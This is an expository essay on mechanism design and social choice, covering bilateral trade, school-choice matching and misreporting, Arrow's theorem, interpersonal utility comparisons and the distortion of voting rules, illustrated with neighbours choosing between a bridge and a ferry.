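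Even when everyone is honest, Owen and Ruth each end up 5 worse off than with no bridge, so the council would have to compel them to take part. The assumption about money is also a strong one. Conitzer and Sandholm call it "quite unrealistic", since it rules out caring about risk or about what happens to friends. (Quadratic voting, a later proposal, charges people for influence by a simpler formula.)

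### One buyer, one seller

Suppose Erika is considering selling her piano to Peter in a private sale that either can refuse. The piano is worth 400 to her and 600 to him, but neither knows the other's figure. A Groves mechanism could charge Peter Erika's value and pay Erika Peter's value. Neither could then gain by lying, but Peter would pay 400 and Erika would receive 600, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 200.

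Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no alternative avoids the problem. They assume that the buyer's and seller's values are independent, that each may lie anywhere within some range, that the two ranges overlap, and that neither person minds risk. Under these conditions, no mechanism can meet all of the following requirements:

- honesty is best on average for both people;
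- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal adds money;
- the object changes hands exactly when it is worth more to the buyer.

By the revelation principle, the same is true of any form of haggling, however ingenious.

They also worked out how much trade is lost if each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The best possible mechanism then produces a sale only if the piano is worth at least 250 more to Peter than to Erika. A simple procedure that achieves this is for Erika and Peter each to write down a price. If his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus 250, and Peter offers two thirds of his value plus 83. If the piano is worth 400 to her and 600 to him, she asks for about 517 and he offers about 483, so they don't trade, even though a sale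 would have gained them 200 in total.

This rule prevents 44% of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable ones, so the pair still get 84% of the possible gain on average. If a stranger fixed the price at 500 and they traded only when both agreed, they would get 75%. Neither would then have any reason to lie. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Ensuring that every worthwhile sale goes through would take an average subsidy of about 167, as much as the average gain from trade.

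The theorem can fail if there are gaps between people's possible values. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. In practice, though, people may miss worthwhile trades even when they could in theory make them all. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018), sellers had costs of 10 or 70 and buyers had values of 30 or 90. An efficient equilibrium existed, but participants still missed some worthwhile trades. Talking face to face beforehand helped, but some still misstated their figures and failed to agree.

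### Can people always bargain their way to a good outcome?

In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people will agree on an efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights. Cara and Gus gain 5 from their firewood trade, but the smoke does Ivo harm worth 10, so he offers to pay them to call it off. But if he doesn't know their gain, he may offer only 4, hoping that is enough. If they don't know how ill the smoke makes him, they may hold out for 12. In either case the trade goes ahead, and the village is 5 worse off than if they had called it off.

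This is the same problem as selling the piano, except that the right to make smoke is for sale. A defender of Coase can answer that private information is a cost of bargaining, and Coase assumed there were no such costs. That keeps his argument valid but makes it much less useful, because people nearly always know things about themselves that others don't.

The council wouldn't necessarily do better, since it doesn't know the figures either. Its advantage is that it can compel people to take part or add money from outside. For public goods, the Academy concludes that efficiency may require "substantial departures from the principles of unanimous decision-making". For firewood or beets, a bigger market is often enough, because each trader then has less influence on the price and less reason to misstate a value.

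### Honest rankings without money

Most countries would not let parents bid for places at state schools. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure that needs only rankings. Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia are applying to three schools with one place each, and the schools rank applicants by criteria such as distance or test scores.

| Student | Preferences | School | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
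| Kim | Hill, Lake, Park | Hill | Mia, Leo, Kim |
| Leo | Hill, Park, Lake | Lake | Kim, Mia, Leo |
| Mia | Lake, Hill, Park | Park | Kim, Leo, Mia |

In deferred acceptance, students apply to their favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to their next choice:

1. Kim and Leo apply to Hill, which keeps Leo. Mia applies to Lake.
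2. Kim applies to Lake, which prefers her and rejects Mia.
3. Mia applies to Hill, which prefers her and rejects Leo.
4. Leo applies to Park, and nobody is left without a place.

All three get their second choice. The result is stable because no student prefers another school where they have priority over the student who got in.

Because acceptances are provisional, Kim lost nothing by trying Hill first, and Lake still took her a round later. In immediate acceptance, which Boston used until economists persuaded it to switch, a school's first acceptances are final. Under that rule, Lake would have filled its place with Mia in the first round, and Kim would have ended up at Park, her last choice. She could have got Lake only by pretending it was her favourite.

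We can also describe deferred acceptance as a menu. The other students' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools Kim could get into, in this case Lake and Park, and she gets whichever of them she ranks highest. Her own list can't add Hill to the menu, so she can't do better than give her true order. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because each student cares only about their own place.

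The guarantee that honesty is the best strategy covers only the side that makes the offers. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) recounts that in the early 1950s, the system that matches American medical graduates with hospitals adopted a version in which hospitals made the offers. Its organisers wrongly assured students that honesty was always their best strategy. A redesign in the 1990s fixed this.

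Stability can also prevent swaps that would benefit both people involved. If Kim and Mia swapped, each would get her first choice and Leo would stay where he is. Deferred acceptance doesn't allow this, because Leo has priority over Kim at Hill.

Many systems also limit the length of the list. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) gives examples from Chicago, Singapore, Turkey and Japan. Under a limit, applicants can benefit from leaving out a favourite school that is almost impossible to get into. But Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that applicants still never gain by putting the schools they do list in the wrong order.

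### Many people misreport anyway

Misreporting is hard to detect in real systems because nobody else knows what people want. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, detected it in Israel's system for admission to graduate study in psychology. Some courses offered places both with and without funding, and applicants ranked them separately. The funding came with no conditions, and the organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was best. Still, 137 of the 704 relevant lists (19.5%) ranked an unfunded place above a funded place on the same course or left the funded one out.

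Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that such obvious misreports appeared in 17–35% of relevant lists in Israel, Hungary and the Australian state of Victoria. In each place, at most a fifth of them changed the result, because the applicant usually wouldn't have won the funding anyway. Those that did change it cost the applicant over $5,000 on average in Israel and over $3,000 in Hungary.

Experience with a real system doesn't eliminate misreporting. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar task for money just after they had taken part in the real match, and 23% misreported.

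In a 2006 experiment, 56–72% of students reported their preferences truthfully under deferred acceptance, compared with 14–28% under immediate acceptance. Some of that truthfulness may be habit, though. When other researchers reversed the procedure so that people did best by listing schools from worst to best, only 16% listed them that way.

*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents. Participants were promised £55 if they got their top choice. Only 26% of parents reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, about the same as the 22% of students, although 88% of participants had passed a quiz on the rules. Misreporting never benefited the participant and rarely changed the result. Under a rival procedure that minimises the average rank of people's assigned schools, far more misreports affected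 the outcome, and 6% of them benefited the participant. These findings suggest that the better argument for deferred acceptance is that people who try to outwit it usually do themselves little harm, not that it makes everyone honest.

Researchers don't agree on why people misreport. In interviews, some parents in Denver and New Orleans said they had listed only one or two schools because they feared that "the system" would use a longer list to send them somewhere unpopular. They were mistaken, but their fear was reasonable for anyone used to job interviews or immediate acceptance. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition. Freer and colleagues, however, found that participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful.

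*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) offers a different explanation: students may leave out a dream school on purpose to avoid disappointment. If so, they aren't making a mistake about the rules, and explaining the rules better won't change what they do. (People can also be honestly mistaken about what they want.)

### Explaining the rules

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested several explanations on 542 people. One group learned to carry out deferred acceptance step by step, and 76% of them worked out a result correctly at the first attempt. But the group scored only 56% on questions about whether lying could help, hardly better than the 54% scored by people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure. A third group, which learned only the menu idea and not the steps,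 scored 71%. People given a textbook-style definition of strategy-proofness scored 62%.

Better understanding didn't make people much more truthful on average. The share of truthful rankings ranged from 48% with almost no explanation to 59% with the menu. Almost all the improvement was among people who scored above about 75–80% on the questions. They were truthful most of the time, while people who scored lower were truthful about half the time. A partial explanation may therefore do very little to make people truthful.

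Another approach is to change the procedure so that the best strategy is easier to see. Shengwu Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any lie. An auction with a rising price meets this standard, because once the price reaches your value, you can't gain by staying in or lose by leaving. A sealed second-price auction doesn't, because an excessive bid might win the object for nothing while an honest bid might lose. In experiments, people bid more honestly when the price rises in steps. But no procedure that always produces a stable matching can be obviously strategy-proof.

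Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that the rising price also helps by leading bidders through a series of easy comparisons. Suppose an object is worth $3.50 to you, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. To see that a bid of $4 is better than $7, you have to think through three possible rival bids. But $5 differs from $4 only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4, and then you would pay $4 for something worth $3.50. You can find the best bid by making only comparisons like this second one. In one experiment Zhang cites, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out. This display removed about half the gap in honest bidding between sealed-bid and rising-price auctions, although people may have just learned from watching the results.

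Students could make the same kind of comparison by swapping two adjacent schools on their list and asking whether the swap could ever help them. It is still unknown whether this would lead to more truthful reports than the menu explanation does.

### The extra communication that honesty requires

Rules that reward honesty can also require people to reveal more. In one of the procedures for allocating the bicycle, Ida states her value and Jonas then says who gets the bicycle. If Ida has to pay what she stated, she will understate her value. Segal points out that the rule would have to charge her Jonas's value to make her honest whatever that value is, but Jonas never states it in this procedure.

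If the goal is an efficient decision, getting truthful reports takes only a few more numbers. After choosing the outcome, the organiser can ask each person what it is worth to them and pay everyone the sum of the other people's answers. Each person then gains the outcome's total value to the group, so nobody benefits from distorting the decision. But for the footbridge, the council would collect 10 from Marta and pay 35 each to Owen and Ruth, a net cost of 60. VCG payments avoid such large subsidies but can require more communication. Lahaie and Parkes found that VCG payments require no extra communication when each bidder wants a single item and there is only one of each kind. With several units of each item, it can be impossible to do much better than working out the whole allocation again without each bidder in turn, which would take 1,230 calculations in an auction with 1,229 bidders,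 including the original allocation.

For other goals, the extra communication can be far greater. Ronald Fadel and Segal proved that if honest people need *b* bits, self-interested people need at most about 2^*b*, so 10 bits could become 1,024. They left open whether the increase could be that large when honesty must be each person's best choice whatever the other participants' preferences are. Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, and Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, independently proved that it could.

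Rubinstein and colleagues' example needs only two people. One has a short piece of information and the other has a list of, say, a thousand yes-or-no facts. The first person can state hers in about a dozen bits, and the second can then announce the outcome. But the payments that keep the first person honest depend on every fact in the list, so calculating them requires roughly a thousand bits of communication. They also found that the communication can grow exponentially again if honesty must be the best strategy even when the other person behaves irrationally. They constructed these examples to be as bad as possible, and nobody has shown that ordinary decisions are like them.

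A weaker standard of good behaviour can greatly reduce the communication needed. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, describes a two-stage mechanism for goals such as efficiency and stability. Participants announce at most five possible outcomes and 4*N* log₂ *N* further bits, where *N* is the number of people, or about 19 further bits for three neighbours. But like Maskin's mechanism and its successors, it depends on participants already knowing one another's preferences.

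## Can rankings be combined into a consistent collective choice?

Even if every report is honest, the council needs a good way to combine them. Majority rule is hard to fault when there are two options, but problems arise with three or more. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

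### Majorities that go round in circles

When the three neighbours voted on each pair of options, the ferry beat both the bridge and doing nothing. Now suppose Ruth is afraid of small boats, so the ferry would leave her 8 worse off instead of 2. She still likes doing nothing best, but she now prefers the bridge to the ferry.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | bridge | ferry | neither |
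| Owen | ferry | neither | bridge |
| Ruth | neither | bridge | ferry |

Marta and Ruth prefer the bridge to the ferry, Marta and Owen prefer the ferry to neither, and Owen and Ruth prefer neither to the bridge. Whatever the council chooses, two of the three neighbours would prefer another option. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each neighbour's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

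If the council votes on two of the options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The result therefore depends on who sets the agenda. Arrow saw this pattern in the US Congress of the 1940s, which had to choose among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

If every ranking were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or one in 18. The share rises with more voters and more options. But real voters don't rank options at random, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

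The economist Amartya Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that cycles are hardest to avoid when people are dividing something up and each cares only about their own share. Suppose the council has 90 to share out. Marta and Owen can vote themselves 45 each and leave Ruth nothing. Owen and Ruth would both prefer to give Owen 60, Ruth 30 and Marta nothing. Marta and Ruth would then prefer to give Marta 30, Ruth 60 and Owen nothing. Marta and Owen would then vote to go back to 45 each.

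### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. In the table below, *x* Pᵢ *y* means that person *i* prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* Rᵢ *y* means that *i* likes *x* at least as much as *y*. P and R without a subscript are the same relations in society's ranking.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every possible R₁, …, Rₙ |
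| Ordering | Society can compare any two options, and its ranking has no cycles | *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*; if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z* |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society | If *x* Pᵢ *y* for all *i*, then *x* P *y* |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | If each Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on *x* and *y*, then so do R and R* |
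| Non-dictatorship | Nobody gets their way on every pair regardless of what others want | There is no *i* such that *x* Pᵢ *y* always implies *x* P *y* |

Arrow proved that with at least three options and two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets all of them except ordering.

His proof for two people shows why the conditions clash. Suppose only Marta and Owen vote. Marta prefers the bridge to the ferry, Owen prefers the ferry, and the rule ranks the bridge higher. Independence requires the rule to do the same whenever they disagree this way, whatever they think of having neither. Now let Marta rank the options bridge, ferry, neither, and Owen rank them ferry, neither, bridge. Society ranks the bridge above the ferry by assumption, and the ferry above neither because both voters do. It must then rank the bridge above neither to be consistent.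 But only Marta prefers the bridge to neither, so by independence she also gets her way on that pair whenever Owen disagrees. Repeating the argument with the options rearranged extends her power to every pair, which makes her a dictator.

To avoid a dictator, the rule must therefore declare a tie whenever Marta and Owen disagree. Suppose Owen now ranks building neither first, the bridge second and the ferry third, while Marta's ranking stays the same. Both prefer the bridge to the ferry, so society does too. They disagree about the ferry and building neither, so those two are tied, and the bridge must rank above building neither. But they also disagree about the bridge and building neither, so those should be tied as well. No rule can both rank the bridge higher and declare a tie. With more voters, the same reasoning applies to groups. A group that can get its way on one pair against everyone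 else can do so on all pairs. Some smaller group within it has the same power, and so on until only one person is left.

### What independence rules out

Arrow's rules take in only rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that letting people report utilities doesn't remove the impossibility if each person's utilities are on a separate scale. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that the obstacle is independence. Marta's utilities are 40 for the bridge, 10 for the ferry and 0 for neither, so the gap between the bridge and the ferry is three times the gap between the ferry and neither. But the council may not use that fact to compare the bridge with the ferry, because it involves a third option. Without the third option, the council can learn only Marta's order from 40 and 10, just as it would from 2 and 1, because her scale has no fixed unit.

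Some voting rules avoid this problem by using a person's ranking of other options as a rough sign of how strongly they feel. The best known is the Borda count, which gives points for each position on a ballot. Arrow considered this reliance on other options a defect. In his example, two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, *x* beats *z* by 10 to 8. If *y* drops out and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, *x* and *z* tie at 7, although all three voters ranked *y* below *x*. Arrow argued that if a candidate dies after the votes are in, officials should cross out the name and use the remaining rankings.

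Pearce replies that rankings of a dead candidate can still provide useful information. He relays an example based on the judgement of Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby and the king proposes cutting it in half. Each woman would most like to have the baby, but the real mother would rather give it up than see it killed. Her ranking of an option that nobody should choose shows who ought to get the baby. Pearce also considers an observer who is uncertain how people feel, treats them all alike and respects their unanimous preferences. Arrow's theorem implies that such an observer must violate independence, so Pearce concludes that the theorem is about what is lost by throwing away information.

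Independence does seem too strict as a test of rationality. But an option's position on a ballot is weak evidence of how strongly a voter feels about it. Marta could rank three similar ferry proposals between the bridge and doing nothing without wanting the bridge any more than before. Voters can also exploit the Borda count by ranking a strong rival last.

Samuelson objected that a society has only one set of preferences at a time, so a rule doesn't need to be consistent across preferences that people might have had. In 1976 other economists proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences, but they had to assume that the rule treats every pair of options alike. Samuelson answered with an example of two people sharing 100 chocolates. If it is better to take one chocolate from a person who has all 100, the assumption implies that it is also better to take the only chocolate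 from someone who has one, since in both cases one person wants the change and the other doesn't.

### Is there no popular will, or too little information?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem shows that populist democracy is impossible, because there is no coherent will of the people for an election to discover. The same ballots can produce different winners under different reasonable rules. Suppose 34% of voters rank three candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, another 33% rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and 33% rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. If only first choices count, *x* wins, although 66% of voters put *x* last. If the candidates are compared in pairs, *y* beats both others. Riker still valued elections as a way to remove bad rulers.

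His argument is convincing when there is a cycle, but the theorem shows only that every rule goes wrong for some rankings, not that it usually does. In this example it seems reasonable to call *y* the majority's choice. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, also defends elections, but does so by arguing that strategic voting usually improves their outcomes. In his models, the candidate with the highest total utility wins more often when people vote strategically, because candidates with broad support attract more strategic votes than those with passionate supporters and many opponents. Marta's false vote for the ferry, which raised the neighbours' total gain from 0 to 13, is a small example. Lehtinen's argument is a good reason not to treat every violation of independence as a failure, though it assumes that different people's utilities can be added up.

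Sen draws a different lesson from the theorem. He thinks votes contain too little information to judge whether a society is doing well. People who don't vote still have interests, and even a complete set of rankings doesn't show who is badly off. Pearce gives an extreme example with five children and two options. The first option gives four of the children 1,001 toys each, but the fifth dies of an illness. The second gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. The four prefer the first option. With only two options, there can be no cycle and no other alternatives for independence to exclude, but the rankings still leave out the most important fact, which is that the fifth child's life is at stake.

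### What comparisons make possible

Suppose the council could measure how well each neighbour's life would go on a scale that means the same for all three. To keep the numbers simple, assume that one unit of money is worth one unit on this scale to each of them, and that Ruth is no longer afraid of boats.

| Option | Marta | Owen | Ruth | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90 | 55 | 15 | 160 | 15 |
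| Ferry | 60 | 65 | 18 | 143 | 18 |
| Neither | 50 | 60 | 20 | 130 | 20 |

A utilitarian council would build the bridge because it has the highest total. A council that put the worst-off person first would do nothing, since that is best for Ruth. Rawls defended a similar rule, but he compared people's resources and opportunities, not their welfare. Both rules always give a consistent ranking, depend only on the options being compared, and have no dictator. They also work where majority voting produced a cycle. If Ruth's fear of boats lowers her figure for the ferry to 12, the totals are 160, 137 and 130.

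The rules depend on the common scale. If the council used units a tenth as large for Ruth, her figures would be 150, 180 and 200. Ruth herself would be no different, but doing nothing would now have the largest total, and the ferry would be best for whoever was worst off.

The two rules need different comparisons. To find the largest total, the council must compare gains and losses, but it doesn't have to know who is better off, since adding 1,000 to all of Ruth's figures would raise every total equally. To put the worst-off first, it only has to know who is better off than whom, not by how much. Sen could therefore show that comparing levels of welfare is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even if nobody can measure the size of a gain.

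*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a result for three or more people when the council can compare both their levels of well-being and their gains. Suppose a rule treats everyone alike, approves any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, ignores people whom the decision doesn't affect, and doesn't always favour the better-off person when two people's interests conflict. The rule must then either choose the largest total well-being or put the worst-off first, turning to the next worst-off to break ties.

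Roberts shows that these comparisons still don't allow a council to become more averse to inequality as the gap grows, which many people care about. Suppose the council thinks that welfare levels of 10 and 10 for two people are exactly as good as 8 and 14. It must then also accept 6 and 18 as equally good, because a change of scale turns one comparison into the other. Avoiding this requires a scale with more fixed points, such as a level at which life is neither good nor bad.

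### Can anyone compare two people's gains?

In 1938 the British economist Lionel Robbins wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", in a passage that Sen quotes. Robbins thought comparisons of utility had no scientific basis. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard agrees and concludes that economists can call a change an improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off.

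Like the convergence test, this standard rejects both the bridge and the ferry if the neighbours pay equal shares. Nicholas Kaldor suggested in 1939 that a change should count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay. The bridge would pass this test. But as Arrow notes, Tibor Scitovsky found cases where a change and its reversal both pass. Avoiding comparisons also prevents economists from reaching any interesting conclusions about inequality, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen.

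The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, thought that comparisons of utility between people become more objective as we learn more facts about their characteristics, with value judgements filling the gaps. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, looks for a common unit in the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This unit would give more weight to people who notice finer differences, which is itself a debatable moral choice.

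Sen's reply is more persuasive because it requires only rough comparisons of people's utility. We can tell that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without measuring anyone's utility exactly. Similarly, the bridge has the largest total even if a unit of money matters up to twice as much to one neighbour as to another. If it could matter three times as much, the council would no longer be sure that the bridge was better than the ferry.

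Sen also argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their feelings can hide how badly off they are. He would compare what people are able to do and be instead of how they feel. Robbins was right that such a choice involves a value judgement, but he gave no good reason for a council to avoid making one.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

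Harsanyi also gave an argument for adding up utilities. Suppose each neighbour ranks gambles by their expected utility, like Marta when she weighed the ferry against a chance of the bridge. Suppose the council ranks gambles in this way too, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the neighbours are. Harsanyi proved that the council must then rank options by a weighted sum of the neighbours' utilities:

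W(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If the council must also approve any gamble that helps someone and hurts nobody, it can use positive weights for everyone.

This is because the council's indifference makes its ranking depend only on the neighbours' utilities. An even chance of two options must also be worth the average of the two, both to each neighbour and to the council, and only a weighted sum meets both conditions.

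The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they can decide everything. Here are three possibilities, using the neighbours' original gains:

| Weights for Marta, Owen and Ruth | Bridge | Ferry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | **30** | 13 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 15 | **28** | 0 |
| 1, 1, 10 | −15 | −5 | **0** |

Equal weights mean nothing until somebody puts the neighbours' utilities on a common scale, because we can double all of Ruth's utilities and halve her weight without changing any result. The council therefore still has to compare people's gains. The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and doesn't require the weights to stay the same when preferences change.

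Some of the theorem's assumptions are also open to question. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might care about fair chances. If giving a bicycle to Ida is as good as giving it to Jonas, Harsanyi's council must think that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ida, though many people would prefer the coin toss. Utilities based on gambles partly reflect people's attitudes to risk, so they may not measure how much better off an option would make someone. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds.

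### Disagreeing along a line

Arrow himself proposed a different way around his impossibility result in 1950. He dropped the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings, but kept his other conditions and still rejected comparisons between people.

The best-known restriction, single-peaked preferences, comes from the Scottish economist Duncan Black. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The neighbours' original rankings fit this pattern if we arrange the options by cost, with the bridge at 90, the ferry at 30 and having neither at 0. Marta's and Ruth's favourites are at opposite ends, and Owen's is in the middle. Once Ruth becomes afraid of boats, no arrangement works, because whichever option we put in the middle is somebody's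 last choice.

Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, there are no majority cycles, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Suppose five villagers want the council to spend 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80 on a path. The median is 30. The three who want 30 or less vote for 30 over any higher figure, and the three who want 30 or more vote for it over any lower figure.

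This method also gives people no reason to lie. The villager who wants 80 can't raise the median by asking for 800, and could only lower it by asking for less than 30. But for the same reason, strength of preference has no effect. The neighbours' median option is the ferry, however badly Marta needs the bridge.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a tax rate or the length of a path. They are much less likely when a decision involves several issues at once, and impossible when three selfish people are dividing 90. Weaker restrictions also prevent cycles, but Sen thinks real preferences would often violate even those. Discussion may bring people closer to ordering the options along a single line, but the council can't rely on that.

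The council can check the ballots for this pattern without asking anyone for their reasons. If the pattern isn't there, and the council still wants a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on irrelevant options, it will have to compare the neighbours' gains or levels of welfare. Rankings can't show either, so the council will need more information about the neighbours, though not necessarily their reasons.

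## How much is lost when people report only rankings, and can they also show how strongly they care?

When the three neighbours reported only their rankings, a majority vote gave them the ferry, although the bridge was worth 17 more to them in total. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of how large such losses can get. It compares the total utility of the best option with the total utility of the option that a voting rule picks from people's rankings:

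distortion = max [total utility of the best option ÷ total utility of the chosen option],

where the maximum is over all the utilities people might have. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule never goes wrong, and a distortion of 4 that it always secures at least a quarter of the best possible total.

### A tie that hides a factor of three

Suppose 100 villagers must choose between a playground and a bus shelter, and 50 prefer each. The rankings are tied, so the council just picks one, the playground. Each villager's utilities for the two options add up to 1. The playground's supporters may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for each option, while the shelter's supporters give it 1 and the playground 0. The total utility is then about 25 for the playground and 75 for the shelter, three times as much. Choosing the shelter would have carried the same risk, because the playground's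 supporters might have been the ones who cared. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a similar example.

Each person's utilities are required to add up to 1 because, without some such limit, one villager could care a million times more than all the others, and no rule could guarantee anything from rankings alone. But the limit also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which settles how to compare different people's gains. If we set each neighbour's worst option to 0 and rescale their figures to add up to 1, Marta values the bridge at 0.80 and the ferry at 0.20. The totals become 0.80 for the bridge, 1.24 for the ferry and 0.96 for neither, so the ferry is now the best option. This version of distortion therefore measures the loss from not knowing how each person's utility is spread over the options,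 but not the loss from treating Marta's need as no greater than Owen's.

### Why more options make it worse

The simplest rule for many options is plurality, which chooses the option with the most first places. With *n* voters and *m* options, the winner is the favourite of at least *n*/*m* voters. Each of them values it at 1/*m* or more, because each voter's utilities add up to 1. The winner's total utility is therefore at least *n*/*m*². No option can have a total utility above *n*, so plurality's distortion is at most *m*², or 100 for ten options.

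That is a poor guarantee, but no other rule that always picks the same winner from the same ballots can do much better. Suppose 80 people vote on ten options. Eight options are each the favourite of ten voters. The other two, X and Y, are nobody's favourite, but the supporters of four options all rank X second, and the supporters of the other four all rank Y second. Say the rule picks option A, whose supporters rank Y second. The voters' utilities might be as follows:

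- A's ten supporters value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each.
- The other 30 voters who rank Y second care only about their favourite.
- The 40 voters who rank X second value X and their favourite at 0.5 each.

A is then worth 1 in total and X is worth 21. Y is also worth 1, so picking it would have been just as bad. If the rule had picked X, or an option whose supporters rank X second, we could swap the roles of X and Y and get the same result. For *m* options, the loss in this example is roughly *m*²/4, so every such rule has a distortion of at least order *m*².

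A voting rule can even do worse by using more of the information in the ballots. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites but all rank a fourth option second. The Borda count will choose the fourth option, which may be worth nothing to anyone. Borda's distortion is therefore unlimited, while plurality, which ignores everything below first place, has the best guarantee available. This seems a better reason to distrust worst-case guarantees than to prefer plurality.

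With few options, the losses are also smaller than the general formulas suggest. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that, in the worst case, each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at nothing. The council can therefore calculate, for any set of ballots, how much more the best option could be worth than the one it chooses. Given the three neighbours' rankings, the best option could be worth up to 4 times as much as the ferry, and up to 5.5 times as much as the bridge or doing nothing. If the council knows only the rankings and accepts the assumption of equal stakes, the ferry is its safest choice.

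### Lotteries and a few extra questions

A lottery does better because no single choice of utilities can make every option in it bad. In the example with 80 voters, a coin toss between X and Y would be worth 11 on average instead of 1. But the lottery must also give some chance to voters' first choices, in case those are all they care about.

Craig Boutilier and colleagues found a simple rule that does this, which starts with a coin toss. On heads, every option is equally likely to be chosen. On tails, each option gets 1 point for every person who ranks it first, ½ for every person who ranks it second, ⅓ for every person who ranks it third and so on, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to its points.

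To see how well this works, let *W* be the total utility of the best option. On heads, the result is worth *n*/*m* on average, because all the utilities add up to *n*. On tails, the best option does well because a voter can value their *k*th choice at no more than 1/*k*, so its points are at least *W*. The points of all the options add up to *nH*, where *H* = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*m*. The best option therefore wins with probability at least *W*/(*nH*), which makes tails worth at least *W*²/(*nH*) on average. The average of two numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so the whole lottery is worth at least

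√(*n*/*m* × *W*²/(*nH*)) = *W*/√(*mH*).

The distortion is thus at most √(*mH*), which is about 5.4 for ten options, compared with at least 21 for any rule without a lottery. *H* grows very slowly, and a more complicated rule by Ebadian and other colleagues removes it, leaving a distortion of order √*m*. No lottery based on rankings can improve on that order.

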